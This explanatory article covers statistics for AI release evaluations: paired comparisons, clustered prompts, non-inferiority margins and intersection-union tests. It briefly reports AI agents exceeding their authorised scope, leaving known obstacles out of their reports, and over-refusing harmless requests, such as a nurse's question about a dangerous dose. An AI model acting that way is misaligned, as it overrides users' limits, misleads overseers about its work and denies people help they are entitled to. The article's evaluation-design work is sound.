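# Designing and analysing AI release evaluations in which several criteria must all pass on clustered prompts

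## The release decision and the statistics it needs

A release evaluation is a set of tests that a developer runs on a new AI model before deciding whether to release it. Suppose a company sells an AI agent (the current model) and has trained a successor (the candidate). The company will release the candidate only if it meets two criteria. It must take fewer unsafe actions than the current model and complete users' tasks about as well. Because failing either criterion blocks the release, the two are called co-primary, a term from clinical trials.

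OpenAI faced this kind of decision in September 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. OpenAI held it back despite this improvement because it missed the company's standard for staying within the scope a user had authorised and for telling the user what work it had done. Nearly two months later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

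*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a paper on training a small model with tasks it proposes for itself, gives a comparable numerical rule. Among other checks, a candidate must beat the current model in a statistical test of improvement that counts each family of related items once, and its accuracy cannot drop by more than 0.05 on the held-out tests of any earlier release.

Some differences between models are so large that they hardly need statistics. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an evaluation in which the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and the new model 0% of the time. Successive releases usually differ by much less. According to OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the next generation of models "performed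 similarly" to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more often left known obstacles out of their reports. When a difference is only a few percentage points, the developer has to ask how much of it is luck.

### Sampling error, bounds and power

Luck comes in through the choice of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts of an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger population of prompts that nobody sees in full. If a model behaves safely on 90% of that population, a draw of 1,000 prompts might well give 89% or 91%. The gap between the measured and the true value is the sampling error, and its typical size is the standard error. For n independent prompts,

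standard error = √(variance of the scores ÷ n).

If responses score 1 for safe conduct and 0 for unsafe conduct, and 90% are safe, the scores have variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The standard error with 1,000 prompts is then just under one percentage point, and halving it takes four times as many prompts.

A developer who wants to avoid shipping a worse model cares mostly about how low the true value could plausibly be. A one-sided lower confidence bound, calculated as the measured value minus 1.96 standard errors, estimates this limit. If the developer repeated the evaluation many times with fresh prompts, the bound would be above the true value in about 2.5% of the repeats. It equals the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side. In simulations reported in *Non-inferiority test for a continuous variable with a flexible margin*, two-sided 95% intervals also gave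 a one-sided error rate of about 0.025.

The candidate passes only when the bound clears the required value. A candidate whose true value exactly equals the required value will then pass about 2.5% of the time, and a worse one less often. The probability of passing a candidate that should fail is the false-pass rate, and its 2.5% ceiling is the level of the test.

Power is the probability that the test passes a candidate that is as good as the developer hopes. Very low power can go unnoticed because an evaluation with too few prompts still produces an ordinary-looking score. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives harmful output on 1% of prompts and a successor that halves that rate. An evaluation using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts, would detect the improvement 22.6% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take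 about 3,679 prompts for each model, with a one-sided test at the looser level of 0.05.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Kaur's figure is based on treating the two models as separate samples. If both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract the current model's score from the candidate's on each prompt and average the differences, with the sign set so that a positive number always favours the candidate. Prompts on which both models behave well, or both behave badly, contribute zero. The effect of drawing an unusually hard prompt largely cancels because it affects both models' scores.

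In Miller's formula, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two models' variances minus twice their covariance, so the more the same prompts are hard for both models, the smaller the error. When the two variances are equal, the proportional reduction in variance equals the correlation between the two sets of scores. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks, which means a 30% to 70% reduction in variance without extra data. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives one half. Correlations on benchmark questions may not hold for unsafe actions, so a developer should check them on its own safety prompts.

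### Better, and not unacceptably worse

The two criteria involve different claims. On safety, the developer wants to show superiority, meaning that the candidate is better than the current model. The null hypothesis is that it is no better, and the test rejects this only if the lower confidence bound on the paired difference is above zero.

Showing that the candidate completes tasks "about as well" as the other model is harder. Finding no significant drop in task completion doesn't show that the two models are equal, because a small evaluation will seldom detect a drop even where a large one exists. Treating that result as proof of equality would reward developers for using few prompts. Clinical trials avoid this problem with non-inferiority tests. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) explains that a non-inferiority trial assumes the new treatment is worse than the old by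 more than a stated margin unless the data show otherwise. With a margin of 3 percentage points, the candidate passes only if the lower confidence bound on the paired difference in task completion lies above −3 points.

A candidate can pass such a test and still be worse. Schumi and Wittes describe the case where the interval lies entirely above the margin but below zero. For example, an interval of −2.5 to −0.5 points for the difference in task completion would show a real loss, but a smaller one than the developer agreed in advance to accept.

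A margin limits the true loss, not the measured loss. The retention check in *The Frontier Must Grow* limits the drop in accuracy to 0.05. If a check like this uses only the measured accuracies, a candidate whose true loss is exactly five points will pass about half the time, because sampling error is as likely to shrink the measured loss as to increase it. Comparing the lower bound with the margin reduces that pass rate to 2.5%.

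### Why related prompts carry less information

All of this assumed independent prompts, but evaluators usually devise a scenario, such as an agent told to tidy a shared mailbox, and then vary the names, the wording and the pressure on the agent. A model that deletes a colleague's mail in one version will probably delete it in several others. Such a set of prompts is a cluster, and each further prompt in it adds less information than an independent prompt would.

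The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much results from the same cluster repeat one another. It is the share of the total variance in results that lies between clusters rather than within them, and it equals the correlation between two results from the same cluster. When the ICC is 0, knowing a prompt's cluster does not help predict its result. All prompts in a cluster give the same result when the ICC is 1, so running more than one of them adds no information.

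Take 10 prompts per cluster and an ICC of 0.10, and write v for the variance of a single result. The variance of the sum of ten results has ten terms of size v, one for each prompt. It also has 90 cross-terms, one for each ordered pair of different prompts, and each of these has size 0.10 × v. The total is 10v + 9v = 19v, where independent prompts would give 10v. Clustering has multiplied the variance by 1.9. This factor is the design effect, and for clusters of m prompts it is

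design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

Kaur calculates the same case for safety prompts built from shared templates. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision. Here, 1,000 prompts in 100 clusters are equivalent to about 526 independent prompts. The standard error grows by a factor of about 1.38, the square root of the design effect.

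Large clusters can greatly increase the standard error even when the intraclass correlation (ICC) is small. In *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, an ICC of 0.01 increases the standard error by 4% with 10 observations per cluster and by 41% with 100, and more than triples it with 1,000.

Correlations measured on language models can be far higher than 0.10. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The ICC within a prompt was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions with about 45 questions generated from each rule, the average ICC was 0.896 and the effective sample size was only about 130. Accounting for this clustering widened the 95% interval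 on an accuracy of 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. Miller found a smaller effect on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, where the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was only 1.10 on another reading test, RACE-H, so no single correction factor will suit every evaluation.

These figures describe raw scores, but a release decision rests on paired differences. Every model in *Who Gets Named* answered every prompt, which made comparisons between models more precise. Inflating the error of those comparisons by the design effect of the raw scores would have corrected it in the wrong direction. Pairing removes the difficulty that a scenario poses equally to both models, but the differences themselves can still be clustered. For example, a candidate model may have learned to leave other people's mail alone in every version of one scenario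 while gaining nothing in another. A release evaluation therefore needs the ICC of the paired difference.

### A constructed example

The calculations from here on use a single example with fictitious numbers. The candidate and the current model answer the same prompts, 10 per scenario, and a grader gives each answer one score for safe conduct and another for task completion.

On safety, the candidate does better than the current model on 10% of prompts and worse on 5%, a true gain of 5 percentage points. Each paired difference is +1, −1 or 0, so its variance is the share of prompts on which the two models' results differ minus the square of the gain, or 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475. On capability, the candidate does better on 5% of prompts and worse on 5%, so there is no true change and the variance is 0.10. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*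 notes that the expected difference in a non-inferiority trial is typically at or near zero.

| | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Superiority | Non-inferiority, margin 3 points |
| Candidate better / worse | 10% / 5% of prompts | 5% / 5% of prompts |
| True mean difference | +5 points | 0 points |
| Variance of the paired difference | 0.1475 | 0.10 |
| ICC of the paired difference | 0.10 | 0.05 |
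| Design effect, 10 prompts per scenario | 1.9 | 1.45 |
| Level of the one-sided test | 0.025 | 0.025 |

A developer in this position faces two separate problems. The first is that clustering increases the standard error. With 1,000 prompts in 100 scenarios, the standard error of the safety difference is 1.21 points if the analyst ignores the scenarios and 1.67 points if the analyst accounts for them. For capability, the figures are 1.00 and 1.20. These differences are large enough to change verdicts. A measured safety gain of 3 points has a lower bound of +0.6 if the analyst ignores the scenarios and −0.3 if the analyst correctly accounts for them, and a measured capability loss of 1 point narrowly passes the margin in the first case and fails in the second. Ignoring the scenarios would also raise the false-pass rate on safety from the intended 2.5% to nearly 8%. Evaluators do make errors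 of this size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's 2026 finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

The second problem, which would remain even if every prompt were independent, is that a good candidate can fail either test by chance. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test and the two results are independent, it passes both only 64% of the time. Dependence between the results can move that figure anywhere from 60% to 80%. The chance of passing both never exceeds the power of the weaker test. The developer does not need a stricter significance level for each test, because a candidate that truly fails one criterion must still pass that criterion's own test.

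## Choosing the criteria and the acceptable loss

"Safer, with no loss of capability" doesn't specify which tasks count, what counts as safe or how large a loss would matter. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, guidance that drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States share through the International Conference on Harmonisation, treats even "mortality" as too loose a measure, because investigators could compare either the proportions of patients alive on a fixed date or the whole course of survival. The guidance calls for an exact definition in the trial's written plan, and regards changing the main measure after anyone has seen which patients received which treatment as almost always unacceptable. A developer who chooses definitions after seeing the scores runs a similar risk of bias, because one of the possible definitions will often favour the candidate.

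### Defining the measured quantity

The 100 scenarios in the constructed example represent a larger population, which the developer has to specify. It could be everything customers ask the agent to do, or only the tasks in which the agent could delete, send or buy something. If these risky tasks make up a tenth of all use and the candidate's safety is unchanged on the rest, a gain of 5 points on them is a gain of half a point overall.

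The developer then defines the score, including whether attempting an unsafe action counts as unsafe if the agent fails to finish it. The developer also fixes the conditions under which the current model and the candidate are compared. In its guidance on control groups, the US Food and Drug Administration warns that a drug may look less effective only because the trial used too low a dose of it. Giving the current model less time or fewer tools than the candidate would be a similar mistake.

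Some runs produce nothing to grade because the agent times out or returns garbled output. Suppose the current model completes 800 of 1,000 tasks and times out on 10, while the candidate completes 780 and times out on 40. If timeouts count as failures, the candidate is 2 percentage points worse. If the analyst drops each model's timeouts, the candidate is 0.4 points better (81.3% against 80.8%). The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) advises against routinely excluding patients with missing data or departures from the trial plan. The same reasoning applies to timeouts, because a user whose task times out gets no result. If the test equipment fails, as in a server outage, the developer can instead rerun the affected prompts for both models under a rule written beforehand.

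A refusal is a valid output, but its score depends on the criterion. An agent that refuses to tidy a shared mailbox scores 1 for safety, because it has done nothing unsafe, and 0 for task completion. An agent that crashes before acting gets the same scores. A candidate can therefore look safer by refusing or crashing more often, and the problem will show up only in its task-completion score.

### Weighting prompts and scenarios

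When scenarios contain different numbers of prompts, the average depends on whether scenarios or prompts receive equal weight. Suppose 80 scenarios have 5 prompts each and 20 have 30 each, for 1,000 prompts in total. Task completion rises by 2 points in every small scenario and falls by 6 points in every large one. The average change is a gain of 0.4 points if scenarios are weighted equally and a loss of 2.8 points if prompts are.

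Equal weight per prompt: (400 × 2 − 600 × 6) ÷ 1,000 = −2.8 points.

Equal weight per scenario: (80 × 2 − 20 × 6) ÷ 100 = +0.4 points.

Both calculations are correct. Weighting prompts equally gives the expected change for a prompt drawn at random from the test set, and weighting scenarios equally gives it for a scenario drawn at random. The two results agree when all scenarios are the same size, as in the constructed example, or when a scenario's size is unrelated to how the candidate performs in it.

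The number of prompts in a scenario often depends more on how easily its author could think of variations than on how often users meet that situation. In that case, equal weight per scenario is the better default, and weighting by actual use is better still if the developer knows the shares. The drawback of equal weight is that a scenario with two prompts counts as much as one with thirty, although its average is much noisier. For the similar problem of hospitals in a multicentre trial, ICH advises avoiding large differences in size and a few very small centres, so that different weightings give similar estimates.

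### Why the capability claim needs a margin

Suppose the developer runs only 200 prompts in 20 scenarios, with the same variance and ICC as the constructed example. The standard error of the difference in task completion is 2.7 points. A measured loss of 3 points then has a 95% interval from −8.3 to +2.3. The interval includes zero, so the loss isn't statistically significant, but it also includes a loss of 8 points.

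A rule that passes every candidate without a statistically significant drop would pass a candidate with a true loss of 5 points about 53% of the time with 200 prompts and about 1% of the time with 1,000. With 25,000 prompts, a measured loss of half a point would be statistically significant, so the rule would block a candidate whose loss few users would notice.

A margin of 3 points removes both problems. The candidate with a true loss of 5 points would pass about 0.3% of the time with 200 prompts, and a very large evaluation could show that a half-point loss was acceptable. ICH rejects the practice of concluding non-inferiority from a non-significant difference.

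Even with a margin, poor measurement can produce a false pass. If a grader scores half of all answers at random, a true loss of 5 points shrinks to an average measured loss of 2.5, which is inside the margin. According to the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), careless measurement can make a superiority trial fail but can make a non-inferiority trial succeed when it should not. Regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. The European Medicines Agency considers a third group of patients on placebo the ideal check, though often an unethical one. AI developers can easily do something similar by running an older model that they know to be worse. If the evaluation can't distinguish it from the current model, a non-inferiority result for the candidate means very little.

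### Setting the size of the margin

The European Medicines Agency, in its older *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin*, says that no single rule covers every case and that the choice needs both clinical and statistical grounds. For an AI agent, the equivalent of clinical grounds is the harm to users. If users give the agent 100,000 tasks a day, a loss of 3 points means 3,000 more failures a day. The developer can ask whether users would accept that many failures and how much harm the failures would do. Complaints about earlier releases may also help. If customers complained after a drop of 4 points but not after a drop of 1, the margin should probably be well below 4.

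The agency's 2025 draft also rejects arbitrary margins chosen so that a trial of affordable size can meet them. If 1,000 prompts cannot exclude a loss that matters, the developer has to run more prompts or give up the claim.

Another method sets the acceptable loss as a fraction of an earlier gain. When the FDA evaluated reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, it pooled the placebo-controlled trials of an older drug, streptokinase. Streptokinase had reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1. Reteplase had to preserve at least half of the lower bound, so its trial had to rule out an increase in mortality of 1.05 points compared with streptokinase.

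In the constructed example, suppose the current model's task completion rate is 8 points higher than its predecessor's, with a lower confidence bound of 6. Requiring a candidate to keep at least half of those 6 points gives the margin of 3. A margin above 6 could let through a candidate no better than the predecessor. The FDA's method assumes that the older drug still works as well as it did in past trials. An AI developer can largely avoid this assumption by running the predecessor again on the new prompts.

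The European Medicines Agency objects to using such a fraction as the only justification, because a large earlier benefit doesn't make a large loss acceptable. If the current model had gained 40 points, a requirement to keep half the gain would allow a loss of 20 points, which most users would find intolerable. The fraction is more useful as an upper limit on a margin that the developer has justified by how the loss would affect users.

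Run-to-run noise limits how small a margin can be in practice. A language model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run, so even the current model may not match its own earlier score. If that score typically moves by a point between runs, a single run of each prompt won't verify a margin of half a point. Sampling the prompts adds more noise. With the 1,000 prompts of the constructed example, a candidate exactly as good as the current model would meet a 3-point margin about 70% of the time and a 1-point margin only about 13% of the time. More scenarios reduce the error, and repeated runs reduce the part that comes from the model's own variability. However, noise cannot justify a loss, because a developer could then get a wider margin by running a worse evaluation.

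Regulators disagree about whether a safety gain can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows it when a product has fewer serious side effects than existing treatments. The European Medicines Agency does not accept an advantage that a company only assumes when planning the trial, and recommends testing for it instead. A release rule with co-primary criteria partly answers this objection, because a candidate must demonstrate its safety gain to pass.

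A developer might accept a 3-point loss of capability in return for a 5-point gain in safety, but a superiority test only shows that the gain is above zero. In a large evaluation, a candidate with a true safety gain of 1 point could pass that test and still lose most of the 3 points of capability allowed. If the loss is acceptable only in return for a substantial gain, the developer should require the lower confidence bound on the safety gain to exceed some minimum, such as 2 points. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) describes the same adjustment for cases, including some vaccine trials, in which a very small benefit isn't enough.

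The margin also applies afresh at each release, so a series of small permitted losses can add up to a large one.

### Absolute margins, relative margins and saturated benchmarks

A margin of 3 percentage points is absolute. A relative margin limits the proportional change, for example by allowing the failure rate to rise by at most 15% of its current value. These two margins are equal only when the current model fails on 20% of tasks.

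| Current failure rate | Highest rate under a 3-point margin | Highest rate under a 15% relative margin |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43% | 46% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% |
| 5% | 8% | 5.75% |
| 1% | 4% | 1.15% |

At a failure rate of 1%, the absolute margin would allow failures to quadruple. The relative margin prevents this, but the evaluation must then rule out an increase of 0.15 points, which may take far more prompts than the developer can run. The developer must also state which rate the percentage refers to. For a model that succeeds 99% of the time, a 5% relative fall in the success rate is almost 5 points, while a 5% relative rise in the failure rate is 0.05 points.

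An absolute margin chosen for one setting can be too large for another. The FDA illustrates this with four hypothetical studies in which a drug reduces the rate of bad outcomes by a quarter. The rate falls from 80% to 60% in one study and from 20% to 15% in another, so the absolute benefit is 20 points in the first and 5 in the second. A 20-point margin based on the first study would be four times the drug's entire benefit in the second. The FDA's experience suggests that relative effects are often more stable than absolute effects when the underlying rates differ.

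A margin that was reasonable on a harder benchmark can be too wide for a saturated one, on which models already score near the maximum. Suppose the current model scores 99% and its predecessor scored 97%. A 3-point margin would accept a candidate worse than the predecessor. The total score may also hide a loss on hard tasks. If only 5% of the tasks are hard enough to separate the models, a 20-point loss on those tasks lowers the total by 1 point. Tightening the margin helps with the first problem, but developers need harder tasks to address the second.

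### Which requirements must all pass

ICH recommends that a trial generally base its conclusion on a single primary measure. The FDA accepts co-primary measures when a treatment must have an effect on all of them to count as effective. Its example is a drug for acute migraine, which may have to relieve both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light.

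*Co-Primary and Multiple Primary Endpoints*, a guide to trial design, suggests asking in advance what the company would do if the treatment passed on one measure and failed on the other, and vice versa. If an AI developer would release a safer candidate that had become slower, speed is a secondary measure, not a co-primary one. The developer should still report speed, but the result doesn't block the release or make up for a failure on another measure.

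Safety and capability criteria can both miss over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything takes no unsafe actions and would pass almost any safety criterion. In the constructed example it would fail on task completion, because both scores come from the same prompts. But many developers measure capability on separate coding or mathematics benchmarks that give a model little reason to refuse. A candidate could pass both the safety test and those benchmarks while refusing to answer a nurse who asks about a dangerous dose. The FDA's guidance on control groups gives a similar example, in which a stronger clot-dissolving drug may look better if the trial counts only deaths but worse if it counts deaths and disabling strokes together.

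Adding harmless but risky-looking requests to the capability test may not be enough to catch over-refusal. Suppose they make up 10% of its prompts and the candidate's refusal rate on them rises from 5% to 25%. If the current model would have completed all those extra refused tasks, overall task completion falls by 2 points, which is within the 3-point margin. If the developer would not release a model with this behaviour, it needs a separate non-inferiority criterion for helpfulness on such requests, with its own margin. Otherwise, it can treat over-refusal as secondary. In both cases, the harmless requests should closely resemble the harmful ones, because a model that refuses because of alarming words will pass an easy set.

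### The case for fewer criteria or a single score

With five independent criteria and a 90% chance of passing each, a good candidate passes all five only 59% of the time. For this reason, the FDA advises careful thought before using more than two co-primary measures. Developers can avoid some of the loss by dropping criteria that largely repeat others or that wouldn't change the decision.

A single weighted score allows trade-offs between criteria, which is an advantage near the thresholds. Suppose one candidate has lower bounds of +15 points on safety and −3.1 on capability, while another has +0.1 and −2.9. The rule in the constructed example rejects the first and passes the second, although many developers would prefer the first. A weighted score could rank the first higher, but the developer would have to state how much capability a given safety gain is worth.

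A combined score can hide a loss on one criterion behind a gain on another. If a candidate gains 12 points on safety and loses 8 on capability, its average change is +2 with equal weights. The change is positive if safety has more than 40% of the weight and negative if it has less. The combined score can be tested statistically, but choosing the weights is a policy decision about whose losses count and by how much. A large enough weight on initiative could have offset GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within its authorised scope.

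ICH warns against making a doctor's overall rating of a drug's "usefulness" the primary measure, because a drug with little or no benefit could match a better one by causing fewer side effects. A model that refuses most requests could earn a good combined score in the same way.

Scoring each response as a success only if it is both safe and complete can still hide a fall in task completion. If the candidate turns 5% of responses from unsafe completions into safe ones, and another 4% from safe completions into refusals, this score rises by 1 point even though task completion falls by 4 points. When a trial uses an overall usefulness rating as a primary measure, ICH recommends considering efficacy and safety as additional primary measures. Similarly, a developer can require candidates to meet every separate criterion, then use the weighted score to choose among those that do.

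## Testing that every criterion passes

The release rule in the constructed example has two parts, each with its own null hypothesis. The candidate should not ship if either null is true, so the null hypothesis for the whole release is a union of the two:

H₀: safety gain ≤ 0, or capability change ≤ −3 points.

H₁: safety gain > 0, and capability change > −3 points.

The candidate passes the intersection-union test only if the test for each criterion rejects its null hypothesis at level α. With α = 0.025, both lower confidence bounds must exceed their limits.

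Berger proposed this test for factory goods in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980), and *Technometrics* published a version in 1982. His example is upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer wants only a small chance of accepting fabric that fails any of these standards. Berger calls this chance the consumer's risk, and it corresponds to the false-pass rate of a release evaluation. The producer's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects fabric that meets all nine.

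### Why each test can use the full 2.5%

Suppose the candidate truly fails at least one criterion, for example capability. It cannot pass the evaluation without passing the capability test, whatever happens on safety. Therefore

P(pass every test) ≤ P(pass the capability test) ≤ α.

The first inequality holds because a candidate that passes every test also passes the capability test. The second holds because that test has level α and the candidate truly fails on capability. The same argument works for any failed criterion and any number of criteria.

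The proof holds however the results are correlated. Berger points out that a realistic joint model of the nine fabric measurements would be very hard to build, since some are counts, some are continuous and some are probably correlated. Safety and task completion are just as awkward to model together, because a single refusal can raise the safety score and lower the task completion score.

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, which here would mean testing each criterion at 1.25%. With 1,000 prompts, the good candidate in the constructed example would then pass the safety test 77% of the time instead of 85%, and the capability test 60% of the time instead of 70%. The developer doesn't need the extra protection, and requiring both tests to pass already reduces power.

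The proof requires each test to keep its false-pass rate within its own significance level. If the analyst ignores the clustering of prompts by scenario, the safety test's false-pass rate is nearly 8%. The whole evaluation can have the same rate, because a candidate well above the capability margin passes the capability test almost every time. Adding criteria would not reliably correct this.

The levels can also differ between criteria. If the developer tests safety at 1% and capability at 5%, a candidate that is no safer passes at most 1% of the time, and one that loses too much capability passes at most 5% of the time. A developer that considers an unsafe release worse than a less capable one may prefer these levels.

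The same reasoning applies to a single criterion with two limits. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) applies it to generic drugs, which must be practically equivalent to the brand-name version. The difference between the two drugs, measured on a logarithmic scale, must lie between −0.22 and +0.22. The company tests each limit separately at level α and claims equivalence only if both tests succeed. An AI developer could do the same for response length if customers would object to answers that became much longer or shorter.

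### How often a bad candidate passes

The false-pass rate depends on how many criteria the candidate fails and by how much. The table uses the standard errors from the constructed example with 1,000 prompts.

| True position of the candidate | Chance of passing both tests |
|---|---|
| Capability exactly at its limit, safety far above its limit | 2.5% |
| Capability exactly at its limit, safety gain of 5 points, independent results | 2.1% |
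| Both exactly at their limits, results correlated at 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Both exactly at their limits, independent results | 0.0625% |

Berger proves that the rate reaches α when the candidate is exactly at the limit on one criterion and far enough inside the limits on the others that it nearly always passes them. This case is realistic for AI models, because safety training could make an agent much more cautious but also reduce its task completion by the full 3 points allowed.

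*Co-Primary and Multiple Primary Endpoints* gives a different reason for omitting the correction, which is that two simultaneous false positives are less likely than one. That is true, but it applies only to candidates that fail both criteria. In the worst case, the candidate meets the safety criterion and only the capability result is a false positive.

The test is very conservative when the candidate is at both limits and the results are independent. The chance of passing is then 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600. With five independent criteria all at their limits, it would be about 1 in 100 million.

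### Whether the test is too strict

This conservatism also affects good candidates. Suppose a candidate meets both criteria, but each true value is only half a standard error above its limit. It passes each test about 7% of the time and, if the results are independent, passes both about 0.5% of the time. A candidate that truly fails on capability can pass 2.5% of the time. Statisticians call such a test biased because its chance of passing some acceptable candidates is below its significance level.

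Since the 1980s, several statisticians have looked for more powerful tests with the same maximum false-pass rate. Berger published some in *Uniformly More Powerful Tests for Hypotheses Concerning Linear Inequalities and Normal Means* (1988). Liu and Berger constructed another, for normally distributed results with a known covariance, in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (1993). It has the same maximum false-pass rate as the likelihood ratio test, which for criteria like these amounts to requiring every bound to clear its limit, but it is uniformly more powerful.

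A simplified test for two independent criteria shows where extra power can come from. Each result is expressed as a z-score, its distance above the limit in standard errors. Twenty bands divide the positive z-scores so that a candidate exactly at the limit has a 2.5% chance of landing in each. The top band contains everything above 1.96, the next runs from 1.64 to 1.96, and the lowest runs from 0 to 0.06. The candidate passes if both z-scores fall in the same band.

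If the candidate is truly no safer, its safety score has at most a 2.5% chance of falling in the same band as its capability score. The same holds with the criteria reversed, so the false-pass rate never exceeds 2.5%. The new test passes every result the ordinary test passes, because those results have both scores in the top band. It also passes results with both scores in the same one of the 19 lower bands. A candidate at both limits therefore passes 1.25% of the time, 20 times as often as under the ordinary test.

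The additional passes make little sense. In the constructed example, a candidate with a measured safety gain of 0.05 points and a measured capability loss of 2.95 points would pass, because both scores are in the lowest band. A candidate with a safety gain of 3 points and a capability loss of 0.8 would also pass, but it would fail if it had lost no capability, because its capability score would move up to the top band while its safety score stayed in the second.

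Other tests can avoid some of these oddities, but Berger cites a 1952 theorem by the statistician E. L. Lehmann that limits how powerful they can be without introducing a similar one. Under conditions that independent results can satisfy, the ordinary intersection-union test is the most powerful test in which a better result never turns a pass into a fail. Any more powerful test must then sometimes turn a pass into a fail when a result improves.

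Suppose such a test passes a candidate with a safety z-score of 1.5. It must then pass every candidate that scores higher on both safety and capability. Consider a candidate that is exactly at the safety limit but so capable that its capability score is nearly always high enough. It would score above 1.5 on safety, and therefore pass, about 6.7% of the time. To keep false passes at 2.5%, the test must require a safety z-score of at least 1.96, and the same applies to capability.

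In *The Emperor's New Tests*, Perlman and Wu (1999) examined cases from the previous two decades where other statisticians had called likelihood ratio tests inferior. They concluded that the supposedly superior test was the flawed one each time, and that at worst such tests supported "unwarranted and inappropriate inferences".

Berger and Senn (2014) debate the drug-equivalence version in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*. Berger and Hsu's more powerful test can declare two drugs equivalent even when the measured difference lies outside the permitted range. Berger accepts that this is counterintuitive but defends the theory because the test keeps its significance level and has more power. He and Hsu also suggested modifications that prevent such results and keep some of the added power. Senn can imagine a case for accepting such a result if a company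 already had strong grounds to believe the drugs equivalent and could run only one tiny study, but he knows of no realistic situation like this. He also thinks regulators are entitled to separate demonstrations that a drug works and that patients tolerate it.

Senn's last point applies to release decisions. Users who rely on an agent to leave their files alone need evidence that it is safe, and they don't get any from its safety and capability scores happening to be close. A test that can fail a candidate for completing more tasks would also give the developer a reason to make its model slightly worse. If the ordinary test has too little power, it is better to run more scenarios.

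### When any pass is enough

The case for a correction is different when one success is enough, because a single false positive can then lead to a false claim. Suppose the developer will announce an improvement if the candidate beats the current model on any of several benchmarks. If nothing has truly improved and the results are independent, the chance of a false announcement is 4.9% with two tests, each with a 2.5% false positive rate, and 11.9% with five.

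Statisticians call this an "any", or disjunctive, rule, while a rule that requires every pass is conjunctive. The "any" rule corresponds to a union-intersection test, in which, as Berger and Senn explain, each component must be tested at a level below α for the whole test to have level α. The Bonferroni correction does this by testing five benchmarks at 0.5% each. The ordinary two-sided t-test has the same structure. The lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* derive it from two one-sided tests, one for a value that is too high and one for a value that is too low. For an overall level of 5%, each side is tested at 2.5%.

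Some release rules combine the two structures. For example, a company might require a safety gain and an improvement on at least one of two coding benchmarks. It can test safety at the 2.5% level and each benchmark at 1.25%. Then a candidate that is no safer passes at most 2.5% of the time, and so does one that improves on neither benchmark. Rules that require a certain number of passes, such as three out of five, need a separate calculation.

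The developer must choose between "all" and "any" before seeing the results. If it plans to require both criteria but releases the candidate after only one passes, it has in effect used an "any" rule without a correction. According to *Co-Primary and Multiple Primary Endpoints*, a drug regulator will reject this switch.

### Five methods for two outcomes

Cluster-randomised trials raise the same choice. *A comparison of methods for designing hybrid type 2 cluster-randomized trials* (Owen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods for trials with two main outcomes: patients' health and how well clinics put the treatment into practice. These trials assign whole clinics, not individual patients, to a treatment, so the calculations have to account for correlation within clinics as well as between outcomes.

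Owen and colleagues calculated the power of each method in 45,000 scenarios with 4 to 30 clusters per group and 50 to 100 people per cluster. They treated three ways of adjusting p-values as separate versions of one method, so the ranks run from 1 to 7. The table includes only the Bonferroni version.

| Method | What a significant result shows | Mean power rank (1 = highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Single weighted test | A weighted combination of the two effects is not zero | 1.61 |
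| Disjunctive test with two degrees of freedom | At least one effect is not zero | 2.06 |
| Combined outcome | The effect on the sum of the outcomes is not zero | 2.13 |
| Conjunctive (intersection-union) test | Both effects are not zero | 4.36 |
| Bonferroni adjustment | At least one effect is not zero | 6.93 |

The single weighted test usually had the most power when the two effects were equal in size relative to the spread of their outcomes, because it combines evidence from both. The disjunctive test had the most power when the effects were very different, and for the largest differences it ranked highest in at least 87% of scenarios. The conjunctive test never had the most power, and in about 70% of scenarios its power was more than 20 percentage points below that of the single weighted test.

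The conjunctive test trailed the weighted test by more than 20 points in 55% of Owen and colleagues' scenarios with 20 clusters and in 40% of those with 30. Their suggestion that the differences become small at about 20 clusters per group is therefore not well supported for the conjunctive test.

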